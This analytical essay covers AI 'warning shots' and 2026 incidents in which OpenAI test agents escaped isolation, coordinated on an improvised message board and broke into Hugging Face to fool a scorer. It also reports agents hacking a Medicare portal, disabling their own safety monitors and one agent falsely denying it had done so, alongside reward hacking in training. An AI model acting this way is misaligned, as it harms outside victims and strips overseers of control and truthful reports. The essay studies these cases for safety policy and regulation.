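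The pseudonymous essayist Gwern discussed the case about a year and a half later in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. By then people had reported Sydney-like personas in models from other companies. One striking example came from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not had the later training that could mask such a persona. Gwern's explanation is that later models learned the character from the many Sydney conversations that journalists and users had published online. If so, Microsoft fixed its own product, but the behaviour still spread to other companies' models. The explanation also gives some support to the role-play objection, since it implies that these models were imitating a character in their training data.

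Gwern mainly argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. Whether an event was a warning is therefore a matter of judgement, and somebody who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't committed to changing their mind in response to any particular event.

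Early signs of danger will also tend to look silly. Gwern compares them to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because they know that almost all children grow out of it, and parents who had reason to doubt this would not find it funny. Sydney's threats were funny because Sydney could not carry them out, but nobody has comparable grounds for expecting AI systems to become gentler as they become more capable.

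Near misses have the same ambiguity. People can see the Cold War's false alarms as a reason to fear nuclear weapons or, because no city was destroyed, as a reason to relax. Organisations that repeatedly choose the second reading drift into what safety researchers call *normalisation of deviance*, in which people tolerate a fault more readily each time it does no harm, until it combines with other faults to cause an accident.

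This is a strong argument against waiting for an incident that everyone will recognize as a warning. But Gwern goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. OpenAI called the July breach a warning shot and paused part of its training, so at least some people who had a reason to dismiss it as a patched bug did not. The circularity also disappears if a government has written down in advance which incidents would change its view. The government could still break that commitment, but it could not easily claim that it hadn't known what a warning would look like.

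### Alarms that come too early

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Most experts ridiculed the claim, and Google fired him. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares name a pattern after him. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, while the technology is still too weak to justify it, and others correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the subject is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as foolish.

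Yudkowsky and Soares's examples include a system by the Japanese company Sakana AI that tried to edit its own code to give itself more time for a task. People used to imagine such events as a bright red line. They write that in practice, society gets used to a mildly alarming event first, then to a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any single event will be alarming enough to stop anybody.

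The pattern is real, but they treat it as more reliable than it is. People have objected to dangerous technologies for decades and then won after one bad accident. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement had seen more of these minor alarms than almost anyone, and they still signed. Habituation is also partly legitimate learning. Someone who has watched fifty alarming demonstrations come to nothing should be less moved by the fifty-first, if it is the same kind of evidence.

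People were right to laugh at Sydney because it could do so little, and METR's reviewers were relatively calm about Anthropic's models for much the same reason. It is a mistake to keep dismissing an incident once that reason no longer holds. Anyone who dismisses an incident because the model was too weak to do much damage should record that reason, and reconsider the incident when there is a model that could have done the damage.

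### Failures that mislead

Some people who work on AI safety worry that a system considerably more capable than today's, if it understood an investigation, might foresee what people would conclude from its failure and fail in a way that misled them. For instance, investigators could credit a weak safeguard with having stopped the system, and then trust the same safeguard with a stronger model. Or the failure could frighten governments into stopping only the system's rivals.

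No incident described here needs such an explanation, and a believer could use it to dismiss any evidence, including evidence that a system was safe. Whether a system that dangerous would reveal itself is a separate question. Still, the possibility limits what a developer can learn when a very capable model misbehaves, is retrained and then behaves well. The developer would want an explanation of the failure that did not depend on the model's account or its later good behavior.

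Current models make this much easier. The agent that altered the audit left the lowered limit in a file where anyone could find it, and testers reconstructed what it had done step by step. Developers can probably take such clumsy failures at face value, so they have more to gain from investigating them now than from waiting for a more impressive failure.

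## The 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far of AI agents attacking outsiders without being told to. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have published long accounts of it. They agree on the main events, but people have explained those events in three different ways, and each explanation implies a different remedy.

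### From the test to Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. From 8 July some agents running on these models left the isolated test environment and reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that the public can now use.

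In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, some internal data and the digital keys to several other systems. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face found no sign, in the first days after the breach, that anyone had altered its public models. Altered models could have harmed many people who download them.

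Hugging Face was one of several victims. The agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used somebody's account on another service that OpenAI has not named. They also attacked OpenAI itself and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), could read 956 stored secrets on its internal systems. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI was lucky the agents hit another AI company rather than ordinary people.

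OpenAI was slow to discover what its agents had done. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to the agents. A day later the staff found stolen Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

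### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on an improvised message board. In less than a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

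The investigators found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers to the test, although early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal them. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and most joined the attack hoping to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. OpenAI explained that its version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

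The agents were fairly well organised. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might teach the group something. The agents also got in each other's way, spread false alarms and apologised for them.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and the investigators found none that concluded it was what OpenAI wanted. One agent decided to carry on, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, but agents on the same board went on to attack Hugging Face. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered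 alerting a human, but none of them did.

The investigation had important limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all their evidence came from the week of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how good the company's safeguards were, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though the researchers said they had marked every cut that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

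They needed the models because most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did much of the reading. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine work. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

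This weakness matters most for the reassuring findings, such as that agents very rarely tried to deceive people, though they often tried to deceive automatic checks. The message count is more reliable because it comes from a copy of the board itself. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) quotes one of the investigators as saying that the difficulty of understanding incidents seems to be growing faster than AI's ability to help people understand them.

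### Negligence

On one view, the breach happened because OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep, who said that humans, not the AI, had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to continue after the warning signs.

There were at least three warning signs:

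- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board and probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

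OpenAI had also switched off or left out most of the safeguards it uses in its products. Some of this was deliberate and reasonable, because a company cannot measure how well a model hacks while a filter is blocking the attempts. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such testing was "totally normal". But OpenAI also did not run its monitors that read models' written reasoning on these tests, even though monitoring a model need not make it worse at hacking. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

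After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In early experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is the best evidence that the company could have prevented the breach without changing the model, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI told METR's team that it had blocked even its own researchers from using the main research model, so the later experiments may well have used a different one.

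Even a real hundredfold reduction has to be weighed against the number of agents. On the message board, one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others, so the important quantity is the chance that at least one agent finds a way out and shares it. If each of *n* agents independently does so with probability *p*, then

**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding (an invented figure). The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 86%. Reducing each agent's chance a hundredfold lowers this to about 2%. But if the company later runs 2 million agents under the same safeguards, the chance is back to 86%. Safeguards of this kind can make up for a bad tendency in the model, but they have to improve as the company runs more agents.

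Rarity also offered limited reassurance in July. Only a small minority of the agents in the tests ever used the message board, but of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

### Obedience

Alan Woodward took the view that the agent had done as it was told and cheated at it in the first days after OpenAI's announcement, when outsiders knew little about what had happened. His view still has some merit. The agents' assignment was to break into software, and breaking into Hugging Face was the same kind of activity. OpenAI had trained the main model not to give up easily, and some agents ran for days.

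Many of the agents had also been given a task they could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, despite many attempts. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, and in some cases the flaw does not allow it. The test's creators did not mean to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. METR's team cites the creators' estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible in the intended way. If that is right, models must have obtained the answers to some of the other 700 tasks in a different way.

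The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks had a lot of time, no honest way to succeed, and no reward for admitting failure. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and take part.

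The agents may also have been obeying one another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it doubted it had permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and they seem to have learned too little about whose instructions count.

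But obedience cannot be the whole explanation. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. An agent that followed them would have stopped and reported that the task was impossible. Hobbhahn said that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways of completing the task, and the agents often reached the same conclusion in their reasoning. The agents that volunteered to wreck their own results to help the group were not meaningfully obeying OpenAI either.

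Visible misalignment does not require malice, and the attack is a clear case of it. Woodward is right that the agents showed no sign of malice or of a secret long-term plan. They were trying to get a good score. But if an employee were told to win a contract and bribed an official to get it, few people would call that obedience.

### Misalignment from training

OpenAI reviewed the main research model's training records and found that two kinds of bad behaviour had worsened as training went on.

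The first was cheating. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected the systems around them and tested the limits of their tools, especially when a tool they needed was missing or broken. Sometimes this worked, and the training rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator privileges on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

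The second was unauthorised communication. Its overall rate stayed roughly level during one training run, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with legitimate training in which agents used an official tool to work together. They apparently learned that cooperating helped, and kept doing it when they had neither permission nor the tool. The main model had also gone through training while an earlier version of the message board existed.

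These findings suggest how a developer could unintentionally teach a model to behave as the agents did in July. Each rewarded cheat makes the next one a little more likely. The records do not prove that this caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that it may have contributed. A convincing test would be to train a second model the same way, but without rewarding the cheating, and compare the two. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the training records, because METR's team had agreed not to study them. But OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it had rewarded hacking, so the admission deserves considerable weight.

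The main research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack. It is unclear how much worse the research model behaved, because the number of agents of each kind in the tests is unknown. But the findings point to reinforcement learning rather than model size, so limiting only the largest pretraining runs would probably not address the cause of the breach.

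### The three explanations and the five tests

Negligence explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, obedience explains why they were hacking at all, and training explains why so many continued after recognising that they had no permission. All three explanations can be true, but their results on the five tests differ greatly.

| Test | Negligence | Obedience | Misalignment from training |
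|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cause lie in training? | No, in how OpenAI ran the test | Partly | Yes |
| Does the hazard grow with capability? | The damage does, but the carelessness need not | Yes, if agents pursue bad instructions further | The ability does, and the inclination may |
| Do other developers share the cause? | Probably | Probably | Probably, though the evidence is thinner |
| Would available fixes remove the cause? | Largely | Partly | Nobody knows yet |
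| Did the harm arise before release? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta said, in the weeks after the breach, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. METR's team also mentions that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards. These reports show that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI, but badly sealed tests could have caused some of the incidents. The reports also provide little evidence about what each company's training rewarded.

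Several findings support a narrow fix rather than a halt. OpenAI ignored warnings that a more careful company would have acted on, and did not use monitoring it already had. Its product settings seem to reduce the tendency greatly. Impossible tasks triggered much of the trouble, and OpenAI can remove many of them or reward agents for saying they are stuck. The company has since promised to introduce such rewards, along with stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If these measures work, they would have prevented the July breach with a small fraction of the disruption a halt would cause.

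But OpenAI had already tried a narrow fix. On 6 July it put the rebuilt internal service back into use with the known weakness repaired. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet. A team that knew about the message board might have made better repairs. Still, the episode suggests that fixing individual weaknesses works badly against agents that can find new ones.

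The findings that favour a halt are about the model. Training rewarded the cheating, the cheating increased, and most of the agents that recognised the attack as wrong joined it anyway. Better isolation would not change any of that. The product settings do not solve the problem either, because developers have to test dangerous abilities with some safeguards off. They will still need either models that behave well without safeguards or test environments that even a model that is very good at hacking cannot escape, and such environments get harder to build as models become more capable.

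On balance, the breach is a strong reason for a developer to stop the kind of training that rewarded this behaviour until it can show that a retrained model no longer behaves this way, including on unfamiliar tasks. This goes beyond a narrow fix, and OpenAI claimed to be doing roughly this when it paused part of its reinforcement learning. The breach is a weaker reason for every developer to halt for a long time, because OpenAI has a plausible account of what went wrong in training and some ideas for fixing it. A long halt would be easier to defend if those ideas had failed.

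### Whether the July breach was isolated

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. If OpenAI is right, we may not learn much about the next model from the breach. Other incidents from the same year make OpenAI's explanation harder to believe.

In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Nobody had asked it to hack anything, so Woodward's explanation of the July breach does not fit the June incident.

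OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government about the attack. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems besides the portal were potentially compromised.

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had taken unwanted actions during ordinary internal work. The company's existing tests had not caught these actions. OpenAI paused access to the model, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

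In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. Posting on a disused wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company, but the delay over Medicare and the silence over the wiki both suggest that the public record of such incidents is incomplete. A lack of reported cases at a company is therefore weak evidence that its models behave well.

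The most worrying later cases came in October, after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and begun to change its training. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two, both during internal programming work. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have taken them too literally. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

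Neither agent attacked anyone, and copying code carelessly is a common human mistake. The false denial is harder to excuse, although a model can give a false account of its work because it has lost track of what it did. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

These incidents are not independent evidence, because they involve one company's models over a few months, and the models probably share much of their training. OpenAI has also not said how many millions of tasks its agents completed without trouble in the same period. The incidents show that agents can overstep even when they are not taking a hacking test and do not have hundreds of other agents encouraging them.

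The October cases are also relevant to whether the available fixes remove the cause. OpenAI's plan after July relied heavily on monitoring to catch what its training had failed to prevent. That plan is much less reassuring if agents sometimes switch off the monitoring, whatever their reason. Until OpenAI can explain why its agents did this, it will have trouble showing that its next model will not do the same.

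## What was halted in 2026, and what existing rules require

OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but no law required it to. The laws on AI incidents mostly require a report. In its own safety policy, OpenAI does promise to halt once a model can do certain dangerous things, whether or not it has done any of them.

### Halt clauses in company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. Most of the policies set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer tests a new model against these thresholds.

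OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the lower threshold, High, would make existing dangers significantly worse, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model at the upper threshold, Critical, could create a danger without precedent, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

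- without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems;
- given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

The promise leaves OpenAI some discretion. Read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt as soon as it has written down which safeguards it needs, although other passages call for safeguards that reduce the risk during development. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the internal group that assesses each model. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival builds an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If it does, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

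Under this framework, an incident matters only as evidence. OpenAI considers everything it knows when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a break-in can help show what the model can do. If the safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI promises to review them. But the halt clauses do not mention a model's conduct. A model could attack strangers every week without triggering a halt if its hacking ability stayed below the threshold. Crossing the threshold would trigger a halt even if the model had never disobeyed anyone.

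Meta has softened its equivalent. Its *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to stop development if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework's entry for the critical level is "Develop with Mitigations".

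The change is smaller than the new label makes it sound. Meta may continue only if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is stricter than only specifying them. But under the same table, Meta may also proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it decides what is acceptable. Meta promises to update its published report on a model after a major incident, and its list of dangerous scenarios includes an AI that disables its monitors, much as OpenAI's agents did in October. An incident at Meta therefore leads to a new assessment, but not necessarily to a halt.

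Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its policy withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards. That may be true if the most careful developer pauses, but every developer can tell itself that it is the most careful. When the Hugging Face breach happened five months later, in July, Anthropic had already given up the promise that a serious incident might have tested.

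### Whether the July models had crossed the line

Four days after OpenAI admitted its part, several safety advocates told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) that they thought the breach had triggered OpenAI's halt clause. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group Midas Project, pointed out that the attackers had worked on their own for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that the unreleased model was Critical.

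OpenAI did not answer that question at the time. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. By OpenAI's own ratings, then, neither of the models in the breach had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on the first condition. Hugging Face and a few other victims are not "many" critical systems, and Johnson conceded that "all severity levels" might require deeper flaws than the agents had used. The second condition is harder for OpenAI to dispute. Nobody had even given the agents the general goal of attacking Hugging Face, yet they devised an attack and carried it out. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that about 700 agents took part, whereas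 the threshold describes a single model. The last reply would be weak, since anyone who has a model can run hundreds of copies of it.

In a similar dispute in February, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. As in the other dispute, the company that stood to lose from a halt was interpreting its own rules. The Midas Project also alleged a violation of California law, which OpenAI denied. The state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

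### Laws that require a report

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists four kinds of incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model dangerously deceiving its own developer, even if no one is harmed.

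A large developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The attorney general can enforce civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. The law does not give any official the power to stop a training run.

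The July breach apparently did not even require a report. A deputy director of the emergency office told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, found the question "far from clear". Nobody died or was hurt, so most of the definition does not apply. The clause on deception might, but the agents mostly tried to deceive automatic checks, not people, and no court has yet considered whether fooling a scoring program counts as deceiving its owner. The agent that removed its own monitor in October and then denied it seems to fit the clause better, if anyone could show that its actions had raised the risk of catastrophe.

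A reporting duty can still help officials decide whether to call a halt, because they cannot respond to incidents they don't know about. It would have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI announced a day after linking it to its agents. It could have mattered more for the attack on Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI took months to disclose, although a report to California would not by itself have reached the Australian government.

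SB 53 also requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but OpenAI's promise to halt is in its *Preparedness Framework*, and the company has named a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the Californian law. OpenAI keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the stages of the company's response to an incident: detecting it, investigating the root cause, containing the damage, fixing the problem and reporting to the authorities where required. Stopping training is not on the list. The state could therefore have trouble fining OpenAI for ignoring its promise to halt. Even a full $1 million fine would be less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Forlini OpenAI had probably spent on computing just to investigate the breach.

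LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require reports of critical safety incidents. New York's requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but the penalty is also a fine.

The European Union can do somewhat more. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to enforce this began in August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. The Commission can now make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, which is rung 4 of the ladder. It can also demand measures to reduce a serious risk, which might conceivably affect how a company trains its models, but the Act does not expressly let it stop a training run. None of these laws clearly allows a regulator to order a pause in one developer's training,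 which is rung 5.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI reached rung 5 voluntarily. Its own announcements give this sequence:

- **Late July.** Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then cleared each kind of work separately.
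- **The following weeks.** It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, including some of Astra's training.
- **7 August.** It announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
- **18 August.** It made the two-week pause public. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.
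- **28 August.** It restarted the large run.
- **1 September.** It declared that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

The hold on the largest run ended ten days after the public learned of it. OpenAI has not said when the hold began, but the company did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July. If the breach prompted the hold, the hold lasted less than six weeks.

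OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. Its announcements describe a pause in reinforcement learning and do not mention one in pretraining. Pausing only reinforcement learning was probably the right choice, because the trouble seems to have come from there.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because of the pause and partly because OpenAI then spent extra time on safety. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, dates the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra to 3 September.

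The new monitoring may use more of OpenAI's computing than the pause left idle. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so if those models account for more than a fifth of the company's computing, a year of monitoring will use more than the company would have lost by leaving all its computers idle for two weeks.

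In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach. OpenAI took the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test where the breach began, and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a separate test involving office work, an automatic reviewer refused one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

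These results are encouraging, but the first test closely copies the event that OpenAI had most reason to train against. It matters more whether Astra would also behave well in situations nobody had prepared it for. The agent that removed its own monitor in October ran on Astra, which OpenAI had described about a month earlier as its most aligned model to date.

The pause probably contributed little to the better scores. OpenAI attributes them to several long-running projects, some of which changed how it pretrains its models. The company used the two weeks mainly to seal off its research systems and extend its monitoring. Those steps address the negligence in the July breach more than the training that taught the agents to cheat.

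### The breach and Astra as separate causes

OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because of the breach and, separately, the evidence that Astra might be Critical. It says Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The order of events helps show which reason explains which measure.

OpenAI cut off code-running models straight after the breach, so that step clearly came from the incident. On 5 August its staff said at Black Hat, a security conference, that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. The slowdown was therefore under way before OpenAI concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, although Astra's results had been coming in for a few days. The spokesperson who explained Astra's delay said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning also seems to have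 been mostly a response to the breach.

OpenAI has not always described it this way. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it added that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Both descriptions could be true, since OpenAI may already have expected to need tighter security for its next models and brought the work forward after its current models caused an embarrassing incident.

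The causes of the longer hold are harder to separate. The runs OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, so it had reason to worry about both what those versions could do and how they would behave in a leaky environment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The rung 2 limits on who could use Astra's hacking skills are the easiest to explain, because the model's ability would have justified them even without a breach.

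The written promise to halt had little to do with these events. When OpenAI found on 6 August that Astra might be Critical, it stopped the work that did not meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. When it declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it said in the same post that the model was safe enough to release. It never announced a complete stop to Astra's development. In fairness, the clause requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But it had expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical, and it was still doing so in mid-August.

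Staff morale may have been another reason to pause. OpenAI's head of ethics and its head of safety systems had recently left, along with two other senior people who had worked on safety. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. He thought that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful. She argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not a fixed number of weeks. By that measure, the length of OpenAI's pause matters less than the fact that OpenAI itself decided it had met the standard.

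### Anthropic's refusal and its later delay

In the incidents Anthropic reported that summer, someone had given its models internet access by mistake, so they did not need to break out. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The two companies had had broadly similar incidents, but only OpenAI paused. The difference in severity may explain this, but so may the companies' different opinions of their own safeguards.

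On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. This delay is also rung 5. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, which is closest to rung 4.

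Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. If so, it was not a response to the Hugging Face breach, though the breach may have made a delay easier to defend to customers and investors. The stated purpose of the delay is believable, given METR's criticisms of Anthropic's monitoring in October. No public evidence supports the suspicion that the company presented the delay as prudence to avoid admitting that something had gone wrong.

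Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have a small effect on the world outside the company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or half a day or less per week of delay. The effect is expected to be smaller than six weeks when rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. But the estimate covers only the postponement. If Anthropic used the six weeks to find a dangerous flaw in its next model, the benefit would be far greater than that of a 3-day postponement.

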